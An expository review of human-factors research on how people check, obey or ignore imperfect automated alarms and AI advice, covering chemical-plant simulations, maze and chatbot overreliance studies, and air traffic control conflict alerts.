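Another option is to grade alarms by how likely they are to be true. Wiczorek and colleagues tested a system with red, amber and yellow alerts, whose PPVs were 0.88, 0.5 and 0.18. On average, participants responded to all 16 red alerts, 12 of 18 amber and one of 34 yellow. Compared with a single alarm, the graded system reduced needless rework but did not significantly reduce misses.

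Manzey and colleagues suggest automating the response to alarms with a PPV above 0.5, since people who can't check such alarms tend to obey nearly all of them anyway. Where the PPV is low but a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, as in a power plant or an aircraft, they recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm.

The plant simulation can't show how well operators would follow such orders. Responding took only a couple of clicks, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made people more willing to obey alarms than they would be in a real plant, where responding usually takes much more work. But misses were penalized no more heavily than false alarms, which may have made people more willing to ignore alarms than they would be if lives were at risk.

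## Experiments in which alarms could be checked

When people can check alarms, a middling response rate does not necessarily mean they are guessing. If 70% of alarms are true, someone who checks every alarm perfectly responds to exactly the 70% that are true. A probability matcher also responds to 70% of alarms, but some of those are false. Researchers therefore have to look at which alarms people respond to, as well as how many.

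In *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity* (Bliss, Jeans and Prioux, 1996), 100 undergraduates did a continuous tracking task while responding to alarms on a computer. Students who could see live information about whether each alarm was valid responded to fewer alarms than students without it, but more appropriately. Anyone who only counted responses could have mistaken this for a cry-wolf effect. The researchers also told some students in advance how reliable the alarm system was, and those students responded more often.

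Bliss's 2003 review found rates of extreme responding of up to 52% when people couldn't check alarms, but only 0–12% when they had alarm validity information. Part of this drop follows from the PPVs in these experiments, because a person who checked accurately would respond to between half and three quarters of alarms and so couldn't count as extreme. The review is good evidence that people used the information, but it provides little evidence about alarms that are mostly false.

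Two other studies came closer to that case. According to Manzey and colleagues, Bustamante tested an alarm with a PPV of 0.18 in 2005 and found that people distinguished true alarms from false ones better when they had validity information, which is unsurprising. Gérard and Manzey reported in 2010 that access to raw data could reduce the cry-wolf effect.

### The plant simulation with a check

For their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues added a "check" button to their chemical plant simulation. A participant who clicked it chose the container from a list, waited two seconds and saw a coloured image of the heat distribution inside. The image always showed correctly whether the product was faulty. Participants could study it for as long as they liked before sending the container for rework or letting it continue. The whole procedure took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't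 work on their chemical orders. If they clicked nothing within five seconds of a container's arrival, it passed unchanged.

The 80 participants were again students, with 16 at each PPV (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). The practice and the points were the same as in the first experiment, but the maximum bonus was €15 instead of €8.

Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 0.7, and its frequency did not differ significantly among those four groups. At 0.9, the most common response was to obey without checking, but only five of the 16 participants did so for nearly all alarms in the second block. The other 11 obeyed between 23% and 82% of alarms without checking and checked the rest. The researchers had predicted that checking would peak at a PPV of 0.5, which was right only for the upper half of the range.

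At the low PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3, 12 of the 23 people who could not check had ignored nearly every alarm. None of the 32 people who could check did so, and only two ignored more than half. People ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first, so experience of false alarms did not make them less responsive, at least over two blocks.

Most of their decisions about alarms were correct:

| PPV | Correct under the best policy without checks | Correct in the experiment with checks |
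| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | between 87% and 95% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 87% |

People made better decisions when most alarms were false than when most were true. Manzey and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical and explain that people checked alarms often when the positive predictive value (PPV) was low.

Participants who obeyed every alarm at a PPV of 0.9 would be right 90% of the time, and checking could only improve on that. To average the 87% in the last row, the group must therefore have left at least about 3% of its alarms unanswered. Perhaps some participants were in the middle of an order and let the five seconds run out. Such a lapse is usually an error when 90% of alarms are true but usually correct when 90% are false, so some of the advantage at low PPVs may come from lapses.

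The checks also took time from the ordering task. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, participants sent an average of 60.51 correct orders per block, 19% fewer than the 74.67 in the first experiment. In that experiment, these groups had sent more orders than the groups with more reliable alarms, partly because they ignored so many alarms. When participants could check alarms, the number of orders no longer differed significantly between groups.

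### Were people checking too much?

Manzey and colleagues describe the frequent checks at very low PPVs as a sort of over-checking. The points in their experiment allow a rough test of this.

A correct decision about a container earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, so avoiding an error was worth 4 points. Without a check, even the best policy is wrong in a share p or 1 − p of cases, whichever is smaller (p is again the probability that the alarm is true). A perfect check removes those errors, so on average:

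value of a check = 4 × min(p, 1 − p) points

This is 0.4 points at a PPV of 0.1, 1.2 points at 0.3 and 2 points at 0.5, then falls in the same steps as PPV rises further.

The cost of a check is harder to estimate. One estimate uses the time a check takes. In the first experiment, people in the low-PPV groups sent 74.67 correct orders in a block of about 13 minutes. At that pace, the eight seconds a check takes are worth 0.77 of an order, or 1.15 points. The other estimate uses the actual fall in orders, which was about 14 per block, worth 21 points. Participants faced an average of about 47 alarms per block, so if they checked all of them, each check cost about 0.45 points.

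| PPV | Value of a check | Net gain if it costs 1.15 | Net gain if it costs 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.75 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.85 | 1.55 |

At a PPV of 0.1, checking was either clearly wasteful or close to break-even, depending on the estimate. At 0.3, it was worthwhile under both estimates, but only barely under the higher one.

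Both estimates of the points lost per check are rough. The higher one assumes that people would have spent all eight seconds on orders at their average pace. It also assumes a 13-minute block, but 100 containers at about six a minute would take nearly 17 minutes, which would lower the estimate to about 0.9 points. The lower estimate assumes that the students in the two experiments were equally good at ordering and that checking alarms caused the whole fall in orders. People also checked some green-lit containers, so the loss per check may have been even smaller. But students in the first experiment spent some time responding to alarms, which hides part of the loss from checking. If long checks delayed the next container, they also made the block longer and left more time for orders.

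The results for whole blocks are similar. At a PPV of 0.3, the rise from 70% to 95% correct was worth about 47 points per block, more than twice the 21 points that people lost by sending fewer orders. At 0.1, the rise from 90% to 98% was worth only about 13 points. "Over-checking" therefore seems a fair description at 0.1, though the loss was probably small. The term is wrong for 0.3, even though people there also sent fewer orders and found that most of the alarms they checked were false.

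People might check more selectively if they could see the results of their choices. In a doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) calculated the best strategy for someone with access to a fully informative check. Schuler then had 125 people do a tracking task while using an imperfect automated aid to look for threats in images. They got feedback after each trial, and their behaviour moved towards the calculated optimum, although Schuler says the strategy needs more testing.

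The participants in the plant simulation got no such feedback after practice. Those who checked an alarm learned whether it was true, but never saw the order they could have completed instead. This may be one reason they didn't learn to check less.

### Why people check alarms that are probably false

An alarm with a PPV of 0.1 and one with a PPV of 0.9 leave the same uncertainty, and the plant simulation penalized a miss and needless rework equally. Yet people checked almost all alarms at 0.1 and obeyed most of them without checking at 0.9. If anything, the effort required should have led to more checking at 0.9. Obeying an alarm took a couple of clicks and ignoring it took none, so checking added slightly less work when people would otherwise have obeyed.

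The students may have cared more about misses than the scoring required. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the cover story, in which participants operated a chemical plant, might have encouraged this. At a PPV of 0.1, losing 1.15 points to a check is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as losing 11.5 points, about three times the official 4. If a check takes only 0.45 points, a miss has to be as bad as losing 4.5. A student who took the story even slightly seriously could have felt that way, and it would then be unfair to call the extra checks a mistake.

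The researchers' other explanation is that people mind being wrong less when they have followed a system than when they have contradicted it. They compare this to "action bias", a term that Bar-Eli and colleagues applied in 2007 to football goalkeepers, who usually dive for penalty kicks even though staying in the middle of the goal would often work better.

Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, tried to separate the two explanations by removing the danger. Participants did a low-risk monitoring task with a neutrally named "assistant system", whose cues were 90% correct for one group and 10% correct for the other. The 10% group put a lot of effort into checking and the 90% group did not, which almost exactly matched the earlier pattern. Günzler and Manzey took this as support for a general commission bias, a tendency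 to do what an automated system suggests, regardless of the risk or whether the system is an alarm.

That is fairly strong evidence against the cover story as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against a dislike of misses, because people were still doing a monitoring task, and wrongly dismissing a cue still meant overlooking something. People may hate doing that even when it has no dangerous consequences.

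A more telling comparison is between green lights and alarms in the plant simulation, because participants checked them at very different rates even when the chance of a fault was similar. When the NPV was 0.93, 7% of green-lit containers were faulty, and participants checked about 40% of all green-lit containers. When the PPV was 0.1, 10% of the containers that set off the alarm were faulty, and participants checked almost every container that set it off. In both cases, doing nothing risked missing a fault, and checking took the same amount of time. Even when the NPV was 0.86, so that 14% of green-lit containers were faulty, participants didn't check green lights significantly more often than at 0.93.

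If people checked only because they feared misses, they should have checked those green-lit containers at least as often as the alarms. So the red light seems to have had an effect of its own. People may have been reluctant to contradict it, or it may just have caught their attention while they were busy with an order. (The comparison is between separate groups of 16 people, and the researchers didn't design the experiment to make it.)

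There is also some evidence that people dislike misses. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students blurry pictures for one second at a time, each showing nine digits. The students decided whether the digit 3 was present, with advice from an imperfect system. They won 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. Before answering, they could give up 2 points to look at the picture for another three seconds.

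Half of the students believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, which showed red for "target" and green for "no target". The other half thought they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid, which used two shades of blue. Within each half, the advice's PPV and NPV were either both 0.8, or one was 0.8 and the other 0.6.

Students looked again more often after "no target" advice than after "target" advice, even when both kinds were right 80% of the time. Both answers took one click, so a tendency to follow the system can't explain the difference. Wiczorek and Meyer think the students were trying to avoid misses, though they say the experiment doesn't settle this. The cancer story also led to more second looks, mainly among students whose system gave many false alarms. Framing may therefore matter more than Günzler and Manzey's result suggests.

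The digits create a problem for this interpretation. Someone who spots a 3 can stop looking, but they have to examine all nine digits to be sure there is no 3. One second may often be long enough to find a 3 but too short to rule one out. People would then want a second look after "no target" advice even if they didn't mind misses. The tissue-sorting version has the same problem, because one "type of tissue" was still a picture with a 3 in it.

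A dislike of misses and a reluctance to contradict an alarm probably both contribute. The green-light comparison makes it unlikely that a dislike of misses is the whole explanation, but we can't tell from these experiments how large each effect is.

### Checking when no alarm sounds

An alarm can also be wrong when it stays silent, and people who can check for danger during silence are very sensitive to this. In the plant simulation, participants could also check containers that got a green light. They checked almost none of these at an NPV of 0.98, but about 40% at 0.93. Out of every 100 containers, one was faulty but got a green light at the higher NPV, compared with nearly four at the lower.

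The same difference had no visible effect in the first experiment, where people could act on a doubt only by sending the container for rework. A small doubt may seem enough reason to check a container, but not to risk reworking it needlessly. When people could check, almost nobody reworked a green-lit container without looking first, whereas a few had overridden green lights blindly in the first experiment at the lowest NPV.

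By the same points calculation, a check at an NPV of 0.93 was worth only 0.28 points, less than either estimate of the points lost by checking. So the clearest over-checking in the experiment was of green lights rather than alarms. At an NPV of 0.72, a check was worth 1.12 points, about enough to make up for even the higher estimated loss.

Manzey and colleagues suspect that a few misses reduce reliance more than false alarms reduce compliance. Schuler examined this in a meta-analysis. Checking fell as either kind of signal became more trustworthy, with a slope of −0.90 for silence and −0.52 for alarms. A fall of 10 percentage points in the NPV went with about nine points more checking, and the same fall in the PPV with about five. The difference between the slopes was marginal (p = 0.08) and could be due to chance.

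If both errors are equally serious and the PPVs are spread evenly around 0.5, the break-even rule predicts no overall slope for alarms, because checking should rise as the PPV approaches 0.5 and then fall. If people check improbable alarms more than probable ones, the slope should be downward. But it could also be downward if misses were the more serious error in some of the experiments, or if most of the PPVs were above 0.5.

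In the plant simulation, a check was a separate action that took several clicks. In many control rooms and cockpits, checking when no alarm is sounding means looking at the gauges now and then. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, measured such looks with an eye tracker. In their flight simulation, 65 students kept a drifting cursor on target with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and watched four engine gauges for faults.

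One group had no alarm. The other four had a red warning light that never gave a false alarm but missed some faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, and the light came on for 11, 12, 14 or 15 of them, depending on the group. The researchers described these as reliabilities of 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%. They told participants that the light wasn't perfect, but not how often it failed. Unnoticed faults disappeared after ten seconds, so participants didn't find out what they had missed.

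Even so, people adapted. With the two best alarms, they spent relatively little time looking at the gauges, and this stayed stable over the three blocks. With the worst alarm, they looked at the gauges more and more, until they watched them about as much as people who had no alarm. The increase came entirely from periods when the light was off, as one would expect from Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance.

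People without an alarm detected 73% of faults. People and alarms together detected 91% with the worst alarm and 96% with the best, and the differences between the four alarm groups weren't significant. These totals hide how much the people contributed:

| Faults the alarm caught, out of 16 | Detected by person and alarm together | Share of the alarm's misses that people caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
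| 11 | 90.7% | about 70% |
| 12 | 92.5% | about 70% |
| 14 | 93.3% | about 46% |
| 15 | 95.8% | about 33% |

(The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that every fault the light signalled counted as detected. The bottom row rests on only one missed fault per person per block.)

Participants with the best alarm probably caught fewer of its misses because they looked at the gauges less. This may have been reasonable, since the alarm caught 15 of 16 faults, so checking the gauges while it was silent rarely revealed anything, and the other two tasks needed attention too. They could have relied on the alarm even more if they had known how reliable it was. After the second block, the two groups with the best alarms rated their reliability at 80% and 87% on average, below the true figures of 87.5% and 93.75%.

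The group with the worst alarm is a better candidate for over-checking. They had to find only five faults per block without the light's help, yet they watched the gauges as closely as people who had to find all 16. Their tracking also got worse over the three blocks, while everyone else's improved. However, they started with much smaller tracking errors than the other groups and finished with similar ones, so they may have neglected the gauges at first, before they learned how much the light missed. Participants earned course credit rather than points, so their checking can't be compared with an exact break-even point.

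## Experiments that changed the cost of checking

In the plant simulation, students checked most alarms when a check took about eight seconds and they had only one other job. The break-even rule predicts that people will check less as the cost of checking, c, rises. This single cost includes both time and mental effort. Time matters more to someone with a lot of other work, and some evidence is hard to interpret even if it appears on the screen at once. Experimenters have tried to change these parts separately.

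### Longer checks

Manzey and colleagues lengthened the check in their third experiment. Sixty students, 12 at each PPV from 0.1 to 0.9, did the same two jobs as before. Previously, the temperature image alone showed whether a container was faulty. Now the students also had to check the pressure by picking the container from another menu, opening a display, waiting two more seconds and comparing the reading with a target. A full check took about 14 seconds.

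Longer checks made little difference to how the students handled alarms. Checking was still the most common response at every PPV up to 0.7. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms, one each at PPVs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.9, six of the 12 students obeyed nearly every alarm without checking, compared with five of 16 when checks were shorter.

Students checked slightly but significantly fewer alarms in the experiment with longer checks than in the one with shorter checks. The length of the check accounted for about 3% of the variation that remained after allowing for PPV (partial η² = 0.034). The fall was larger for green lights (partial η² = 0.085), and both falls were similar at every PPV. The paper's abstract describes the benefit of making checks available as "independent of the effort needed", which is fair if it means that people still rarely ignored alarms, but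 too strong as a description of how often they checked.

Even the small fall is uncertain, because Manzey and colleagues compared two separate experiments without randomly assigning students between them. The students with longer checks also did only one block of 100 containers, while the figures for shorter checks are averages over two blocks. In the earlier experiment, students ignored fewer alarms in their second block than in their first, so practice might explain part of the difference.

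It is also unclear whether the longer check made students lose more points from orders. At the pace of the first experiment, students could earn about 2 points from orders in 14 seconds, which is the most a check could be worth under the scoring. If they had lost that much, almost none of their checks would have raised their scores. Forty checks with six extra seconds each add up to four minutes, enough for about 23 orders, but these students sent an average of 58.98 correct orders, while students with shorter checks had sent 58.78 in their first block.

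One possible explanation is that the next container didn't arrive until the check was over, even though a 14-second check lasts longer than the roughly ten-second gap between containers. If so, longer checks mainly lengthened the session and took little time from orders. The experiment would then show that students put up with some extra clicking and waiting, but not that they keep checking when each check takes a lot of time from their other work.

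### More competing work

The fourth experiment used the eight-second check again and added a third job. Another 60 students had to replace the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order, while also handling orders and alarms. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points.

This time, behaviour changed a lot. At a PPV of 0.1, students ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. None of the 16 students who had the same alarm but no third job had done that. Those two counts alone are weak evidence, because if three of these 28 students were always going to ignore nearly every alarm, chance would put all three in the group of 12 about 7% of the time. Checking remained the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5, and at 0.7 obeying without checking became more common.

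The students seem to have chosen to ignore alarms that were nearly always false. If they had been too busy to respond within five seconds, they should have missed more alarms at every PPV, but unanswered alarms were rare at PPVs of 0.3 and above.

That was mostly sensible, because checks that take more work stop being worthwhile at very low and very high PPVs first. But students checked significantly more at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7, even though a check was worth the same at both. So the extra work reduced their tendency to check alarms that are probably false, but didn't remove it.

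Manzey and colleagues suggest that busy participants began to trust the alarm system more. But these participants ignored most of its alarms at a PPV of 0.1, which seems inconsistent with greater trust.

 Checking less when busy doesn't require any change in trust, because the same check now takes time from more work.

With the extra job, students also checked green lights less often. At an NPV of 0.93, they checked about 9% of them, compared with about 40% when they had only orders to send. These checks had been the hardest to justify in terms of points, so much of the checking the students gave up had been excessive.

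The reported statistics make it possible to compare the third job with the longer check. This table shows how far each reduced checking relative to the second experiment, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people in the same group differed from each other):

| | Longer check | Third job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in checks of alarms | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Fall in checks of green lights | 0.61 | 0.77 |

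(The paper labels the 0.76 result as an effect of PPV, but its degrees of freedom fit the difference between experiments.)

For alarms, the third job had about twice the effect of the longer check. For green lights, the two effects were much closer.

In theory, the two changes caused similar increases in the points students gave up to make a check. The longer check took 1.75 times as long. In the fourth experiment, students earned about 163 points per block from orders and coolant together, while students in the second experiment had earned about 88 from orders in their first block. Students therefore gave up about 1.85 times as many points, on average, for each second away from the other jobs. This is probably an overestimate, since coolant exchanges included waiting time that students could use for a check.

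If only lost points mattered, the longer check should have reduced the checking of alarms about as much as the third job did. The simulation may have waited during long checks, as suggested above, so participants would have lost fewer points by checking. A third job also divides attention, and someone who leaves a valve sequence half finished has to remember where they were. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

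Manzey and colleagues cite other evidence that workload itself has an effect. In Bliss and Dunn (2000), a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect. In two other studies they cite, busier people complied more with decision aids that were right 60–70% of the time.

### Graded alarms

If people can't check every alarm, graded alarms, which Balaud and Manzey (2015) call likelihood alarm systems, could help them choose which ones to check. With the red, amber and yellow alerts that Wiczorek and colleagues tested, people could obey red alerts, ignore yellow ones and check only amber ones.

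How much this should help depends on the cost of a check. The table compares that system, whose alerts had PPVs of 0.88, 0.5 and 0.18, with a single alarm covering the same 68 cases. If an error costs 4 points, as in the plant simulation, and checks are always right, the best policy loses this many points:

| Cost of a check | Single alarm | Graded alarm | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
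| 1 | 68 | 50 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 102 | 59 | 43 |
| 3 | 117 | 68 | 49 |

When checks take very little time or effort, it is best to check everything, and the grades add nothing. The grades should become more useful as checks take more time or effort.

The experimental results don't fit this prediction. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) reports two studies in which people had other tasks and could check graded alarms against further information. Graded alarms had no benefit over a single alarm when the researchers raised the cost of checking. Changing the proportions of the different alerts didn't affect performance either.

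Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found a similar result with student pilots. The pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while an alert helped them watch for conflicts with other aircraft on a cockpit display. An alert with three levels was no better than one with two.

The calculation assumes people follow the best policy, and the plant experiments suggest they wouldn't. Students checked nearly every alarm at a PPV of 0.1, so many would probably check yellow alerts with a PPV of 0.18 too. That would lose most of what the grades could save. If this explains the results, graded alarms might help more when people are busy enough to ignore the alerts least likely to be true. But both results are failures to find a difference, so a modest benefit could still exist.

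### Raising the stakes

Under the break-even rule, making errors more serious should have much the same effect as lowering the cost of checks. In the blurry-digit experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, a second look was worthwhile if it cut the chance of an error by more than 10 percentage points, whether students believed they were screening for cancer or sorting tissue. Students took more second looks under the cancer story, which suggests that the story made errors feel worse even though the penalty for them was the same.

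Students using a system prone to false alarms took the most second looks of any group under the cancer story and the fewest under the tissue story.

Students in the cancer group with many false alarms also often took a second look after "no target" advice, even though that advice was right 80% of the time. This is some evidence that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. The plant experiments did not find this.

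In a counting task, people relied on an imperfect decision aid more when verifying its answer cost more, and less when errors cost more. The participants, 16 adults aged 65 to 74 and 16 aged 18 to 28, could accept the aid's answer or count for themselves. Overall reliance did not differ significantly between the age groups, but the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference with groups this small. The costs seemed to influence the two groups differently.

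### Evidence that is hard to judge

In the plant simulation, a check gave a clear answer once the image appeared, but often the evidence is available immediately and is hard to interpret. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) varied this difficulty in five studies with 731 people.

Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to pick the one that the path from the start led to. An "AI" suggested an exit, but it was really a simulation that the researchers had set to be right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Because the AI was simulated, the studies are about how people use evidence, and improvements in AI since 2023 don't affect them much.

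Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). When the suggestion was wrong, the route always went through a wall, so a careful person could catch every error. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

On small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference, presumably because people could easily solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference on medium mazes either. On the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, it substantially reduced overreliance. At every size, written directions were no better than no explanation, although they contained the same information as the highlighted route.

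The paper gives the size of these effects as model estimates, which appear to be in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. On that reading, the table shows what each change would do on the largest mazes for someone who had been accepting half of the wrong suggestions:

| Change | Wrong suggestions accepted afterwards | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | 16% | 7–33% |
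| Highlighted route instead of no explanation | 15% | 6–29% |
| The same change in the study of pay | 8% | 3–15% |
| 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | 28% | 19–40% |

The last two rows come from one study of 114 people, so they are the easiest to compare. Making errors easy to see had a larger effect than multiplying the bonus by 50. The estimate of the bonus's effect is fairly rough, because each person saw only two wrong suggestions at each bonus level.

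In an even clearer version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, though they had only about 45 chances to do so between them. The result suggests that people rarely follow advice they can plainly see is wrong.

These results don't show how often people checked. Someone who accepted a wrong suggestion may not have looked at the route, or may have followed the directions, lost their place and missed the wall. In the break-even rule, a clearer route lowers the cost of a check (c) and raises the share of errors that checking catches (h). Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute their results mainly to people choosing whether to make the effort, but failed checks could explain part of them.

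Their last study is better evidence that people dislike the effort. The researchers repeatedly offered 76 people a choice between a full reward with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller reward with the suggestion and an explanation. They adjusted the smaller reward to find out how much each person would give up for the explanation. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions. Those credits were worth just under 2 cents, or about six seconds' pay at the study's basic rate.

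It is uncertain how far the maze results apply to other tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried a similar design with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped early because the effects did not seem large. They had expected five paragraphs to be much harder to check than one, but many participants skimmed for key words. In the maze studies, the written-directions group also joined after the highlighted-route group had finished, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two. The comparisons between the plant experiments have the same limitation.

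### When checking is only a click away

Easy access to evidence doesn't guarantee that everyone will use it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. A button below each answer opened a web search for the question, and participants could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

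In total, 87% of participants used at least one checking tool, but that includes people who only sent another message to the same chatbot. This is a poor check because the chatbot may repeat its mistake. About 28% opened no outside page for any question.

Checking was mostly a personal habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. In the researchers' model of who visited such pages, differences between people made up about 90% of the variation that the measured factors left unexplained, and differences between questions almost none. People were no more likely to search when the chatbot was wrong. They searched more when they thought a question was hard for it, and much less if they said they trusted chatbots. (They rated their trust after the task, so what happened during it may have influenced their answers.)

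Overreliance persisted despite this checking. The model implies that an otherwise average participant whose first chatbot answer was wrong would agree with roughly 35% of wrong answers from a neutral chatbot and about 53% from one with a warm, enthusiastic style. Warmth didn't significantly change how often people checked, so it seems to have affected how they used the evidence.

Visiting more web pages did not predict better answers, probably partly because the researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The accepted answer was 2009, but many sources point to an Estonian law from 2000, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm the chatbot's wrong answer.

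People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used the tools more than usual. So the tools may not have caused the higher accuracy. People who choose to consult several AI systems may be better at this kind of task anyway.

People who didn't search weren't necessarily careless. A correct answer earned a bonus of 10 pence, so when half of the answers are wrong, even a perfect check would gain only 5 pence on average, about 14 seconds' pay at the study's hourly rate. The people who searched every time may have been checking too much, at least if they cared only about money.

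Yazan and colleagues did not vary the cost of checking, so their study can't show whether a more convenient search would have changed anyone's habits. The sample is also unusual, since most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

### Which cost matters most?

The best evidence suggests that competing work is the main influence on whether people check an alarm. Adding a third job made people ignore some alarms again and changed which ones they checked, while a longer check reduced checking only a little at every PPV. But the longer check may have lost students very few orders, so a check that took several minutes, or during which other work visibly piled up, might have a much larger effect.

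These experiments don't yet show whether the mental effort of judging evidence matters more than workload. The plant experiments counted checks, the maze studies counted accepted errors, and none varied both effort and workload. A fair test would randomly assign people to short or long checks, light or heavy workloads, and clear or obscure evidence. It would keep the clock running during checks and record separately whether people looked at the evidence and whether they understood it.

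Until someone runs that test, a designer whose check already takes only a few seconds will probably gain more by reducing operators' other work, or by making errors obvious at a glance, than by making the check slightly faster.

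## Observations of air traffic and railway control rooms

Students in the plant simulation had to click through menus to check an alarm. Air traffic controllers have the evidence in front of them all day, so observing them can help show whether the laboratory results hold for trained staff.

A controller's radar display shows the position of each aircraft, with a small block of text giving its call sign, altitude and other details. A conflict alert warns that two aircraft may soon come closer together than the rules allow. In the basic calculation described in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), the software projects both flight paths a short time ahead and gives an alert if the aircraft would come too close at any point.

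A controller can make much the same projection by watching the two aircraft and comparing their altitudes. Controllers also have information that the software lacks. For example, if two aircraft are flying towards each other but one will turn left in 12 seconds, the software gives an alert because it doesn't account for the planned turn. The conflict disappears when the aircraft turns, and a controller who knows about the turn can see at a glance that no action is needed. The alert appears in the same block of text as the altitude, so checking it may take little more than reading that block.

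Controllers can also spot a conflict before the alert. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021) point out in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* that controllers don't wait passively for alerts. They use other software to look ahead, including an indicator that can show a possible conflict up to 20 minutes in advance.

### False alerts at five facilities

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 conflict alerts from five US facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the response took, and whether the aircraft came too close to each other.

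Overall, 47% of the alerts were false (a PPV of 0.53). Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses to them, or more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other. Controllers often acted before the alert. These results fit the laboratory finding that people who can check alarms rarely stop responding to them.

But it doesn't show that the radar display was the reason. Nobody varied the chance to check, and trained staff responsible for people's lives might respond to every plausible alert even if they couldn't check. The PPV wasn't especially low either. In Getty's experiment, most responses were quick at a PPV of 0.39, even though participants couldn't check.

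Five facilities are also very few for this kind of comparison. If the researchers compared one average per facility, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate cry-wolf effect. False alert rates also differ between facilities for reasons that may themselves affect responses, such as traffic, airspace and equipment. For example, a facility with many military training flights might have many false alerts but otherwise light traffic, which would make real conflicts easier to spot and could hide a cry-wolf effect.

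### Why most alerts got no response

Allendoerfer and colleagues listened to recordings of controllers' radio and telephone calls around 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings, which indicate that an aircraft may be getting too close to the ground or an obstacle. They counted a message as a response if it addressed the situation, whether it told a pilot to turn or only pointed out another aircraft.

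| Type of alert | Number | Got a response | Aircraft with special status | Estimated share that were unnecessary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict, en route | 231 | 38% | 52% | 87% |
| Conflict, near airports | 376 | 56% | 43% | 81% |
| Low altitude, en route | 46 | 9% | 85% | 97% |
| Low altitude, near airports | 132 | 39% | 13% | 87% |

Aircraft with special status included military flights in reserved airspace, training flights, and helicopters whose pilots had agreed their routes with controllers beforehand. Alerts for these flights usually needed no response.

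Many other alerts ended too quickly for a response to matter. The researchers estimated that a controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to recognise a problem and change the aircraft's path. But 31% of en route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, and 36% of those near airports lasted 15 seconds or less. In these cases, either the controller had already acted or the conflict went away by itself.

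When controllers responded to a conflict, they had usually started before the alert. This was true for 67% of the 394 aircraft that got a response. When the alert came first, controllers took a median of 78 seconds to tell a pilot about the other aircraft and 88 seconds to give an instruction such as a turn. Allendoerfer and colleagues think controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed. If so, a slow response could reflect careful checking rather than distrust.

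The last column of the table combines alerts that got no response with alerts for which the controller had already acted. For en route conflicts, that is 62% plus about two thirds of the remaining 38%, or 87%. This figure includes correct warnings about dangers the controller already knew about, so it isn't the share of alerts that were false. Including those warnings is one reason the figure is so much higher than the 47% that Wickens and colleagues found.

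The two studies are probably not independent. The FAA gave Allendoerfer's data to outside researchers for further analysis, and Wickens worked at one of the organisations that received them. Based on research in other workplaces, Allendoerfer and colleagues had warned that so many unnecessary alerts would make controllers less responsive. Wickens and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it.

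### What an unanswered alert means

Allendoerfer and colleagues classed all the unanswered alerts (62%) as nuisances, rather than as signs of neglect by controllers, because none led to an operational error (a case where aircraft came closer to each other or to an obstacle than the rules allow). *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gives the same percentages as estimates of how many alerts were "unnecessary".

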